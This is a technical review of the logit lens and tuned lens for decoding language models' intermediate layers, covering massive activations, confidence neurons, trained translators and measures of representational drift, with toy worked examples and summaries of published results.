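*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values of this size in many models. It counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA-2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. That one value raises the root mean square to 41. Normalization divides by the root mean square, so the 90% of ordinary values below 0.6 end up below 0.015. The massive values appear abruptly at layer 2, hardly change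 until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. In normal use, the model therefore seldom applies the final normalization to massive values at full size, but the lens does so at almost every layer.

However, massive activations occur at very few positions. In Llama-2 7B they appear only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, and in Llama-2 13B and GPT-2 only at the first token. In some larger models, such as Mixtral 8x7B, they can also appear at words like "and" and "of". Baroni and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, where the norm of the first token jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. Massive activations can therefore ruin the readings at those positions, but they do not explain bad readings at other positions, such as the near-uniform distributions read from Llama-2's early layers in multilingual experiments.

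Outlier dimensions are a better candidate, because they are large at many positions. Sun and colleagues looked for them in two LLaMA-2 models, using an existing definition that requires magnitudes above 6 in a quarter of the layers and 6 per cent of the tokens. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B, none of which coincided with the dimensions of the massive activations. Coordinates just above that threshold would distort a reading only slightly. With ten values of 6 among ordinary values of 0.3, the final normalization would shrink the rest by a factor of only 1.4. The distortion could be greater if the outliers are much larger or if the unembedding responds strongly to them. Belrose and colleagues note that such dimensions are unevenly spread over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation of the states from there on.

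### Neurons that change only the confidence

Training appears to preserve parts of models whose main function is to produce this same shrinking effect. The toy model can show the effect if it has a third coordinate where all three tokens have a zero. The state (7, −1, 0) then gives "queen" a probability of 72 per cent. The state (7, −1, 20) has three times the root mean square, so every logit is a third as large and "queen" gets 50 per cent, but the order of the three words stays the same.

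Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work like this in the last layer of GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA-2 7B and other models. A neuron here is a single feed-forward unit that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. These neurons have unusually long vectors that have little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the state have almost no effect on any logit, and the neurons write almost entirely along those directions.

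To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalization adjust and once holding its denominator fixed. Fixing the denominator made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect on the loss for six suspected confidence neurons. One of the six raises the model's uncertainty when a passage repeats itself. Capping its activation on repeated passages cut the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, by up to 70 per cent. The fine-tuned models of Baroni and colleagues independently support the mechanism. Once the normalization divides by a constant, removing such neurons has no effect on the loss, and the models become overconfident.

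Because these neurons are in the last layer, readings from earlier layers lack their adjustment. Just before the last layer, the lens may rank the tokens exactly as the model does but be far more confident, which would count as disagreement under the KL divergence.

Stolfo and colleagues also found last-layer neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Readings from earlier layers lack this adjustment too, and in this case its absence can change how the tokens rank. The size of the adjustment depends on the text, so a trained constant can supply only its average.

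### Which control removes which distortion?

These distortions call for different remedies. Some of the remedies do less than one might expect.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Compare ranks instead of probabilities | Any flattening or sharpening that affects all tokens alike | Bias towards particular tokens; wrong axes |
| Rescale the states of each layer before the normalization | Nothing, because the normalization cancels it | Everything |
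| Rescale the logits of each layer | The average flattening at that layer | The ranks, right or wrong |
| Add a trained constant at each layer | The missing average of the later layers | Errors that vary with the text; wrong axes |
| Leave outlier dimensions out of the reading | Their flattening and their bias towards particular tokens | Wrong axes in the other dimensions |
| Skip the first token and the delimiters | Most massive activations | Outlier dimensions at other positions |

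An experimenter should remove outliers only from the copy of the state that goes to the lens. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in the running LLaMA-2 7B model, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing, which shows that the model uses them as constants. In the lens's copy, zero is the better choice, because the average values would flatten the reading just as the originals did.

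The distinction between ranks and probabilities matters for interpreting the bias of 4 to 5 bits that Belrose and colleagues measured at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, because a bias of that size could come largely from flattening. A completely flattened lens would give all 50,257 tokens the same probability, favouring none over any other. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* counts token frequencies in English Wikipedia, where the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. If the model's average output roughly follows those frequencies, the flat lens would have a bias of more than 3.5 bits.

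Flattening cannot explain the failures in ranking, though, such as the input tokens that the lens returned for BLOOM and OPT-125M, because shrinking all logits by the same factor doesn't change their order. Results from the Qwen2.5 models tested by Hu and colleagues also suggest that flattening isn't the main obstacle. If it were, the ranks should become accurate before the probabilities do, but in those models the KL divergence generally passed its threshold first. This is weak evidence, since the thresholds are arbitrary. The remaining explanations are either a bias towards particular tokens, caused by a missing constant or an outlier, or a real difference in the axes.

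None of these studies runs the lens on the same texts with each control switched on in turn, which a direct answer would require. Belrose and colleagues introduce the trained constant as a step towards the tuned lens, but their main comparisons set the plain lens against the full correction, which also includes a matrix, so the gain they report could in principle come mostly from the constant. Their other measurements make this less likely. When they left the two outlier dimensions of Pythia 12B out of the comparison, the covariance of the states still drifted steadily from layer to layer, and a constant can't correct that drift because adding it to every state leaves the covariance unchanged.

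## Does decoding through a trained translator show alignment with the output layer?

Decoding through a trained translator does not by itself show alignment. The tuned lens applies a trained affine map to a middle layer's state before the unembedding, and it gets sensible predictions from many layers where the logit lens fails. This shows that an affine map can convert the layer's state into a form the unembedding can decode, but the map may rotate every axis to do so.

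### How the tuned lens works

For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train a translator, which consists of a d × d matrix A and a vector b:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A h_ℓ + b)

If A is the identity matrix and b is zero, this is the plain logit lens. The documentation for *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's software package for the method, justifies the extra map by saying that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer.

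The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only A and b, so as to minimize the average of

D(p ‖ q_ℓ)

where p is the model's final distribution over tokens and q_ℓ is the distribution that the lens reads at layer ℓ. This is a distillation loss, because the target is the model's own output, mistakes included, and not the word that really comes next. Each translator starts as the identity. Training then takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in all, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. *LatentLens* (2026), which follows the same recipe, writes the map as h + Wh + b with W starting at zero, so that weight decay pulls it back towards the identity.

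Because training starts from the logit lens, the trained translator should rarely match the output less closely than the logit lens does. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than the fact that there is one.

An alternative to the translator is to train a new unembedding for each layer, with one row per token. For a model with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, that takes about 205 million numbers, compared with 17 million for A. Belrose and colleagues found that a new unembedding also needed many more training steps and often gave worse predictions. It would also reveal less about geometry, because it could give each token a direction unrelated to its direction at the output. A translator has to move all the tokens' rows with a single matrix, so its success shows that the arrangement of the rows carries over to the layer, at least up to a linear map.

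Belrose and colleagues compared the logit lens and the tuned lens by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. On the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout, and its results varied less between separately trained models. Its bias was also much smaller in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM, it had lower perplexity with or without the model's last layer.

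The translators also work on a fine-tuned version of the model they were trained on. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by training LLaMA 13B further on conversations. Belrose and colleagues attached LLaMA's translators to Vicuna's unembedding and compared them with translators trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of conversations, there was no significant difference. On general web text, using LLaMA's translators raised the divergence from the final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. That is not negligible, since it amounts to about 1.2 bits per token if an English token is around four bytes long. Fine-tuning thus seems to leave the relation between the middle layers and the output largely intact, though this result doesn't establish what that relation is.

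### What a perfect translator implies about directions

Write w = g ∘ (u_a − u_b) for the difference between the rows of tokens a and b, with the gains of the final normalization folded in. Under RMSNorm the tuned lens then gives

log [q(a) / q(b)] = (Aᵀw · h_ℓ + w · b) / r(A h_ℓ + b)

The second term in the numerator is constant for each pair of tokens, and the denominator affects only the confidence, as it does in the model itself. So if the lens reproduces the model's output, the layer has a linear feature for every contrast in the output, with direction Aᵀw in the layer's own coordinates.

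Linear maps keep parallel vectors parallel. If the difference between king and queen is parallel to the difference between man and woman at the output, the two differences remain parallel after multiplication by Aᵀ, so a concept in the sense of Park and colleagues also has a single direction in the middle layer. But linear maps do not generally preserve angles, so two concepts at right angles at the output may be nearly parallel in the middle layer.

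In practice the match is approximate, and looser for some contrasts than for others. The KL divergence weights each token by its probability at the output, so a large error in the log-odds between two very unlikely tokens adds almost nothing to the loss. A translator can therefore have a low training loss and still give a poor direction for a contrast between tokens the model rarely predicts.

Native alignment asks for more than the existence of Aᵀw. The logit lens reads the contrast along w itself, so the two lenses agree on it only if

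Aᵀw = λw for some positive number λ

and the constant w · b is small. (They can also agree if the states never vary in the directions where Aᵀw and λw differ.) In the language of linear algebra, w has to be an eigenvector of Aᵀ. This can hold for one contrast and fail for another. It holds for every possible contrast only if A is a multiple of the identity.

Rotating the toy model's middle state shows how far apart the two conditions can be. The rows are still king = (1, 2), queen = (1, −2) and table = (−1, 0), and the final state is still (7, −1). The middle layer now holds every final state turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x) and the middle state is (1, 7). The last layer adds (6, −8), which turns it back to (7, −1).

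The translator that does the same job is

A = [0 1; −1 0], b = 0

where the semicolon separates the two rows. It sends (1, 7) to (7, −1), and the tuned lens agrees with the model exactly, on this state and every other. The contrast between queen and king is w = (0, −4), and Aᵀw = (4, 0). In the middle layer, gender is on the first axis. Dividing (4, 0) · (1, 7) = 4 by the root mean square of 5 gives log-odds of 0.8 in favour of "queen", as at the output.

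The logit lens normalizes (1, 7) to (0.2, 1.4) and gives "king" a probability of 96 per cent. It measures gender along the second axis, but this layer uses that axis to encode whether the word refers to a monarch or a table. The lens therefore gives "king" a higher probability than "queen" for every monarch. On texts with as many kings as queens, it would be right about half the time, by chance.

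Belrose and colleagues compare their method with model stitching, in which earlier researchers used an affine map to join the bottom layers of one trained network to the top layers of another, with little loss of performance. There is no reason to expect separately trained networks to share coordinates, so an affine map's success inside a single model is not evidence that its layers share them. A translator close to a multiple of the identity would be better evidence, as would one that still works at other layers. Belrose and colleagues found that translators do still work at nearby layers.

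### Can the translator do the later layers' work?

So far the translator has only undone a change of coordinates. It might also carry out a step of reasoning that the model leaves to a later layer, and we can't always tell the two apart from the numbers alone.

Suppose the middle state is (7, 1), the final state is (7, −1), and the translator flips the sign of the second coordinate. The network could already have "queen" in the middle layer but store gender there with the opposite sign. Or it could have read "The king's wife is the", hold "king" in the middle layer in the output layer's coordinates, and compute "queen" in its last layer. The states and the translator are the same in both cases. In the second case, the logit lens correctly reads "king", and the tuned lens replaces it with "queen", which the network has not computed yet.

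The distillation loss does not exclude this. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) repeats the usual defence that a lens trained on the model's own output cannot learn anything the model has not computed. This is true of the model as a whole, so the lens cannot learn facts that the model lacks. But the output also depends on what the later layers compute, and training rewards a translator at layer 10 for imitating as much of that computation as it can.

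The translator's form limits how much it can imitate. It works on one position at a time, so it cannot fetch a word from earlier in the text, and it is affine, so it cannot apply a rule only when some other condition holds. The same map also has to work for all kinds of text. On "The king himself is a" the flip would be wrong in the second network, so a translator trained on both kinds of sentence would have to compromise. Training on broad text is therefore a safeguard that a translator fitted to a narrow task lacks.

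Some results do not fit the idea that a trained translator only predicts the model's final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models example questions with wrong answers, then asked a new question. With the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance by the output layer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports a similar result for Gemma 4 E4B on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose best possible predictions can be calculated exactly. The translators' predictions from intermediate layers were closer to the best possible ones than the model's own output was, even though the translators were trained only to match that output.

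The paper concludes that a near-optimal prediction is present early and that later layers move away from it. This is plausible, but a translator trained to match the model's final output can also outperform it by failing to reproduce its more erratic mistakes, since an affine map is simple. The experiment with wrong examples is harder to explain this way because it compares layers on prompts that systematically mislead the model.

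For each multiple-choice question, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the top answer decoded from Pythia 12B stopped changing, and the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. On all eleven tasks, answers that the model learned late in training also tended to settle at later layers. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight tasks. On one of these, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. A translator that always supplied the final answer would not be expected to produce this pattern.

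### Does the model use the directions that the lens uses?

Belrose and colleagues introduced causal basis extraction to test whether the model uses the information that the lens decodes. The method finds the directions that most affect the lens's output, then removes those directions from the model as it runs.

To erase a unit vector v from a state, they replace the state's component along v with its average over the data. The influence of v on a function f is

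σ(v; f) = E [ D( f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased) ) ]

The procedure searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to that one, and so on. It then gives each direction a second score, for its influence on the model, by erasing the direction at every position of layer ℓ and running the remaining layers.

At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens's output but little effect on the model's. The model was more sensitive overall, and every direction changed its output by at least 0.002 bits. One likely reason is that later layers also use the direction at earlier positions, which the lens does not.

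This is good evidence that the tuned lens does not rely on features that the model ignores. Some of the correlation, though, probably arises just because erasing a direction in which the states vary a lot will change almost any function of them. The result is also not evidence for or against native alignment. In the rotated toy network, the lens and the rest of the model are the same function of the middle state, so their scores would agree perfectly. The scores would also agree in the network that turns "king" into "queen" in its last layer, because both readings depend on the second coordinate.

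Even if the lens and the model rely on the same directions, changes along those directions may affect their predictions differently. Belrose and colleagues test this by measuring stimulus-response alignment. They take the ten most influential directions at a layer, replace the state's components along them with those from another text, and record how the log-probabilities change in the lens (the stimulus) and at the model's output (the response). After subtracting the average change over tokens, they compute the cosine between the two lists of changes, giving likely tokens more weight. A cosine of 1 means all the log-odds changed in the same proportions in the lens and the output.

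In Pythia 160M, a twelve-layer model, alignment was higher at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues present this as support for the tuned lens, but the gap is modest. In the rotated toy network, the tuned lens would score 1 and the logit lens would average about zero, because its reading would move at right angles to the model's response. A small gap is what we would expect if the logit lens's readings were already partly right about the direction of change, at least where alignment is well above zero. However, the ten directions were chosen separately for each lens, so the comparison is not clean, and the model is small.

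### Coherent words from shuffled weights

The map itself can make a reading look meaningful. Belrose and colleagues found this when they decoded the model's weights instead of its states. Many weight matrices in a transformer contain vectors as long as the hidden state, and decoding such a vector gives a list of top tokens. They scored each list by how similar its tokens were to each other in a separate set of word embeddings, then repeated the exercise with the entries of each matrix shuffled at random. These are some of their scores for the smallest Pythia model:

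| Vectors decoded | Logit lens, real | Logit lens, shuffled | Tuned lens, real | Tuned lens, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main output directions of attention heads | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| Input weights of feed-forward neurons | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| Output weights of feed-forward neurons | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.153 |

Shuffled weights decoded with the tuned lens score about as well as, or better than, the best real weights decoded with the logit lens. For the output weights of neurons, shuffled weights reach 94 per cent of the real weights' score. A translator that stretches a few directions will return related tokens for almost any input.

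The relevant measure is the margin between real and shuffled weights. Belrose and colleagues state that this margin is consistently larger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, but in their results it is larger for only five of the eight kinds of vector they tried. It is smaller for the other three, including the output weights of neurons (0.010 against 0.011). In preliminary tests on larger models, both lenses did poorly.

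These controls concern weights, and a hidden state from real text is a more natural input for a translator. They don't undermine the perplexity results, which compare the lens with the model's actual predictions, but they weaken the case for treating a list of related words as evidence in itself. A direct test of the words is whether acting on them has the predicted effect, and there is little evidence that it does. In OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues switched off the twenty neurons whose decoded output looked most toxic. The share of toxic completions fell from 50 per cent to 43 per cent when they chose the neurons with the logit lens, and to 39 per cent with the tuned lens. In four other small models, neither lens led to a noticeable drop.

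### Fitting the final state instead of the output

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They leave the unembedding out of the training altogether and find, by ordinary linear regression, the matrix that minimizes

‖A h_ℓ − h_(ℓ′)‖²

for any two layers ℓ and ℓ′. The data were 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each. If ℓ′ is the last layer, this tests the premise of the derivation more directly than the tuned lens does, because the target is the final state and not just the distribution it produces.

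The baseline is the identity map, which assumes that all layers share one space. Across the 48-layer GPT-2, regression predicted later states better than the identity did. In BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, the identity failed between most pairs of layers. These scores exaggerate the evidence against shared axes because they also penalize differences in vector length. If the final state were exactly five times the middle state, the axes would match perfectly, but the identity would explain only 36 per cent of the variance.

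Their test on predictions avoids this problem because GPT-2's final normalization removes the length. Yom Din and colleagues checked how often the top token from the mapped state matched the model's own. Up to layer 44, regression beat the identity by more than 20 percentage points. In the early layers, its top token matched the model's 28 to 45 per cent of the time and was among the model's ten most likely 62 to 82 per cent of the time. Some of that early success may come from frequent words, as with a trained constant, because regression without a bias term can still produce one from any coordinate that hardly varies.

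The fitted maps generalized fairly well. When Yom Din and colleagues trained them on Wikipedia and tested them on news, or the other way round, accuracy fell by 5.5 to 8 per cent on average for GPT-2 and hardly changed for BERT. So the maps capture something general about the network rather than patterns specific to one kind of text.

*Jump to Conclusions* also tests replacing individual parts of each layer with linear maps. Replacing attention did the least harm, even though the replacement cannot move information between positions. The paper suggests that the model has often gathered what it needs from the context by the middle layers. If so, a translator that works on one position at a time loses little there, which would help explain why the tuned lens works as well as it does. The paper does not explain why the rest of the computation is so nearly linear.

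### Recent uses and their limits

Current work mostly treats the translator as a standard tool. For example, *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trains translators for Indian languages. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examines how a network completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The relevant parts make sense only at layers 9 to 11 through the logit lens, but from layer 3 through the tuned lens, where one neuron already promotes "worst". At layer 5, another neuron decodes to "opposite", and an attention head decodes to "ever", "imaginable" and "possible". The paper describes a "rotated middle" where the abstract work happens.

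A neuron that decodes to "worst" at layer 3 is weak evidence of alignment with the output layer, because the translator is trained to map anything that leads to "worst" directly to that word. Decoding to "opposite" is stronger evidence, because the model doesn't go on to write that word. But each of these vectors is written by a single component, which is close to the case where shuffled weights produced coherent words, so a control with shuffled weights would be useful here.

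Steering experiments also test the idea that the middle layers are rotated. Steering a model means adding a vector to its hidden state to change what it writes. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, took the average state on prompts with a given answer, subtracted the average state on other prompts, and added the difference at each layer of Gemma-2-2B in turn. In the rotated toy network, this would work in the middle layer, because the last layer rotates the added vector back along with the rest of the state. If Gemma's middle layers are rotated in the same way, the tuned lens should be a good guide to where steering works and the logit lens a poor one.

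Billa found the reverse in most cases. For four of five kinds of question, steering worked best, or practically as well, at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate. Steering at the layer where the tuned lens was most accurate gave 8 per cent of the best effect for analogies, 47 per cent for sequences such as the days of the week, and no useful effect for arithmetic. Geography was the only kind of question for which the tuned lens indicated the right layer and the logit lens was badly wrong. This suggests that the later layers do not simply process an added vector as the translator does. The evidence is limited because the steering vectors came from only three prompts with the target answer for analogies and four for word changes.

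The same study also tested a more powerful map, a small non-linear network trained on the correct answers and placed before Gemma's unembedding. With this network, most of the sequences could be completed from layer 1 on, while the logit lens did not reach 10 per cent until layer 19. Billa takes the gap as a sign that the model encodes the answer non-linearly, but the added network could itself have learned that Thursday follows Wednesday. Tuned lenses gave their first correct readings only two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, which is some evidence that an affine map and a distillation loss do limit what the probe learns for itself.

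A test is uninformative if the translator is too restricted. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms when added to its state. Decoding these vectors seldom gives correct answers, so the paper tests whether a tuned lens would reveal the answers in a "rotated dialect". In the best case, the share of correct tokens rose only from 3.4 to 5.3 per cent. However, this version of the lens can only rescale and shift each coordinate, which makes it the wrong test for a rotation. No rescaling of the axes could have repaired the readings in the toy example. The paper instead calls the test more conservative and treats the failure as more telling for that reason.

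What a translator is trained to predict matters as much as the form of its map. *LatentLens* tested the tuned lens on the positions of a language model that hold pieces of an image. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 points for one pair of language model and image encoder, and lowered it for the other three. A translator learns to predict the model's output at a position, and the output at an image position need not describe the image.

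Translators trained on narrow data may also overfit. *Latent reasoning sprint 1*, an informal study, looked at a small Llama model that reasons in six hidden vectors before it answers. Translators fitted to those vectors tended to mirror the final layer, which suggested overfitting, and *Latent reasoning sprint 2* reports that they fail on other activations. In the only worked prompt, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and each member then recruits 2 more. The logit lens showed 8 and 16, which are correct intermediate steps. A translator trained on ordinary text showed 10, which the post treats as the final answer, although the correct total is 24. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

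### What the readings contain besides a prediction

A tuned-lens reading can also carry information irrelevant to the prediction. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" They then trained probes to recover other facts about the image from different sets of numbers.

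The final logits of "yes" and "no" contained little besides the answer and some information about image quality. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on those two logits predicted which of eight colours the object was with 14 per cent accuracy, barely above chance. A probe on the tuned-lens logits of the same two tokens at every layer reached 62 per cent, and one on the best single hidden state reached 85 per cent. The tuned-lens logits also contained some information about background objects that no question mentioned.

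The derivation above explains how this can happen. At each layer, the contrast between "yes" and "no" is a measurement along one direction, Aᵀw, and training doesn't force every other feature to be at right angles to it. If the object's colour shifts the measurement slightly, and by different amounts at different layers, a probe can infer the colour from the pattern across layers.

Fedzechkina and colleagues also gave the probe a larger set of final logits, two for every layer of the model, so that it had as many numbers as before. It now named the colour with 85 per cent accuracy. For background objects, the final logits and the tuned-lens readings gave roughly comparable results. About seventy measurements of a rich state reveal a lot about it, whether they come from different layers or from the final logits of different tokens. The extra information in the tuned-lens readings, beyond the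 two final logits, therefore doesn't show whether the middle layers share the output layer's coordinates or use different ones.

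## How far do representations drift with depth, and how is that measured?

A translator corrects for the difference between a layer's coordinates and those of the output. Researchers have also tried to measure this difference directly. They call it representational drift, meaning a change across depth in the directions and scales that carry the same information. The measures often disagree because some also respond to new content in the state, while others miss changes that would ruin a logit-lens reading.

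### Covariance across the layers of Pythia 12B

Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the hidden states at every pair of layers in Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies over a body of text and how each pair of coordinates varies together. For two layers with covariance matrices S and T, the similarity is

⟨S, T⟩ / (‖S‖ ‖T‖)

where ⟨S, T⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖S‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors. Norm growth doesn't affect it, because multiplying all the states of a layer by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

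Outlier dimensions affect the similarity between two layers' covariance matrices. Consider a hypothetical model as wide as Pythia 12B, with 5,120 dimensions that each have a variance of 1 until two of them jump to 1,000 at layer 4. A layer before the jump and a layer after it have a similarity of only 0.07, although the other 5,118 dimensions haven't changed. Any two layers after the jump have a similarity close to 1 unless the other dimensions change enormously. In Pythia 12B itself, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison in this way. Without them, the similarity falls smoothly as the layers get further apart. Belrose and colleagues also found that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, and suggest this is why the logit lens may misread earlier states.

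Covariance can change between layers even if existing features keep their directions, because later layers can write new information into directions that previously had little variance. A layer can also have the same covariance as the last layer but represent tokens very differently. For example, if it held every final state multiplied by −1, the covariance would be identical, but the logit lens would rank every pair of tokens in the opposite order.

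### Using a translator at the wrong layer

Transfer penalties test more directly whether two layers encode predictions in the same way. Belrose and colleagues used the translator trained for layer ℓ to decode layer ℓ′, and measured the penalty as the increase over its loss on layer ℓ. In Pythia 12B the penalties were low overall and lowest between neighbouring layers. They had a rank correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity, so pairs of layers with less similar covariances generally had higher penalties. Some of that correlation would be expected anyway, because both quantities depend on how far apart the layers are.

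The penalties were also asymmetric: moving a translator from a layer with the outlier dimensions (layer 5 or later) to a layer without them gave a larger penalty than moving one the other way. A translator trained with the outliers present may depend on them, for instance by using its bias to cancel their average. The definition of the penalty may also contribute to the asymmetry. Early layers hold less information about the next token, so even a translator trained for an early layer has a higher loss there than a late layer's translator has on its own layer. Subtracting the loss of the translator trained for ℓ′, the layer the translator is moved to, would remove this effect.

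The logit lens is a special case of this experiment. The last layer needs no translation, so its translator is the identity, and applying the logit lens at layer ℓ means using the last layer's translator there. Even when penalties between neighbouring middle layers are low, the logit lens may decode those layers poorly, because small changes in the representation can add up over the remaining layers.

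### Why the size of a translator is a poor measure

The distance between a translator's matrix A and the identity, ‖A − I‖, is an imperfect measure of drift, partly because it depends on the model's width. For a random rotation of d dimensions it is about √(2d), which is 39 for 768 dimensions and 101 for 5,120, so values from models of different widths can't be compared without a reference value. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses the random-rotation value as its reference when it compares two training checkpoints of Pythia 70M at layer 3. The fitted rotation between them is 16.8 from the identity, against 32.0 for a random one. If every plane turned by the same angle, that would be about 44 degrees.

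Translators are harder to interpret than fitted rotations, partly because of how they are trained. Belrose and colleagues start each one at the identity and apply a weight decay of 0.001, whose effect depends on how the software stores the map. If it stores A, decay pulls A towards zero, which looks like drift. Under plain gradient descent at their learning rate, a direction that doesn't affect the loss would shrink by about 12 per cent over the training run. If the software stores W = A − I, as *LatentLens* does, decay makes drift look smaller. FAR and EleutherAI don't specify which is stored in their documentation of the tuned-lens package, so anyone interpreting ‖A − I‖ should check the code first.

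The loss also leaves much of A undetermined. If a layer's states vary only along the first of two axes and are zero on the second, the translator

A = [1 5; 0 1]

gives the same readings as the identity, though ‖A − I‖ is 5. Real states vary at least slightly in most directions, but where the variance is tiny the loss hardly constrains A, and the result depends on the starting point and the decay. The reverse can happen with outliers. If an entry of A differs from the identity by just 0.05 but multiplies a coordinate of 1,000, it moves the state by 50. In a short post, william s, in *william s s shortform*, reports a conversation with a researcher who worked on the tuned lens and comes to a related view, that by default it learns only the transformation needed to predict the output token. A translator may thus be a poor guide to how features unrelated to that token change between layers.

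The final normalization and the softmax cancel other changes completely. With a zero bias, A = 3I gives the same readings as the identity, but ‖A − I‖ is 2√d, larger than for a random rotation. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so A can also add a vector that has the same dot product with every unembedding row. In *Lens Migration*, levmckinney moved the published lenses to a rewritten version of the software, which returned different logits but very similar probabilities.

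Weighting by the states themselves solves several of these problems. Let Σ be the covariance of the states at the layer and μ their mean. The average squared difference between a translated state and a merely rescaled one is

E ‖(A − cI)(h − μ)‖² = tr[(A − cI) Σ (A − cI)ᵀ]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and c is the scale that makes the result smallest. Dividing by tr(A Σ Aᵀ) turns it into a share between 0 and 1. Directions in which the states never vary no longer count, and neither does a uniform change of scale. Outliers still count heavily, even if the unembedding barely responds to them. Inserting the covariance C of the unembedding rows, with the gains folded in, gives

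tr[C (A − cI) Σ (A − cI)ᵀ]

which measures how much the relative logits change before normalization. An equal shift of all the logits drops out because C is computed after subtracting the average row.

A simpler option is to compare the outputs by averaging the KL divergence between the tuned lens's and the logit lens's distributions at each layer. Differences that the normalization or the softmax cancels don't affect this measure. However, it also includes the effects of any flattening of the probabilities and of the later layers' average contribution, which the logit lens leaves out. To isolate the matrix's effect, one could first give the logit lens its own trained constant and a trained scale for its logits. Even then, a large divergence could mean that the translator was performing computation that the model leaves to later layers.

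### Two layers can match perfectly and still need different unembeddings

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure of similarity between layers. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) explains that it compares the pattern of similarities between examples. Linear CKA subtracts the mean from each layer's states, computes the dot product between the states for every pair of texts, and takes the cosine between the two layers' tables of dot products. Rotating a layer changes its coordinates but not its dot products, so CKA can't detect the rotation.

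The toy model shows what this means for the unembedding. Its rows are still king = (1, 2), queen = (1, −2) and table = (−1, 0), and the middle layer again holds every final state turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. For four texts, this gives:

| Final state | Model's top token | Middle state | Logit lens's top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, −1) | queen | (1, 7) | king |
| (7, 1) | king | (−1, 7) | king |
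| (−7, 1) | table | (−1, −7) | queen |
| (−7, −1) | table | (1, −7) | queen |

The dot product of the first two states is 48 in both the middle and final layers. All the other pairs match as well, so the CKA between the layers is exactly 1. The logit lens gets one text out of four right. Unlike CKA, covariance similarity detects this rotation, dropping to 0.04 because the large variance has moved from the first axis to the second.

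Other popular measures are insensitive to even more. Oskin (2026) points out in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that SVCCA and PWCCA, which are based on canonical correlation analysis, stay the same under every invertible linear map, and that none of these measures can detect a rotation relative to the unembedding. They suit comparisons between separately trained networks, where the choice of axes is arbitrary, but native alignment depends on that choice.

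*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) records the angle between a token's states at consecutive layers for Pythia and other model families. This angle is equally sensitive to rotation of the axes and to new content. For example, a layer that adds a long vector along the unembedding row for "queen" turns the state considerably without changing any axes.

### Nearly linear steps between layers

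Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a linear map predicts each layer's states from those of the layer before. Let the rows of X and Y be the states of the same tokens at two adjacent layers, with the mean subtracted and each matrix scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1. Their score is

1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

In GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models, the score was about 0.99. This seems to strongly support the assumption that the later layers act almost linearly. If they do, a linear feature at the output could correspond to one in the middle layers.

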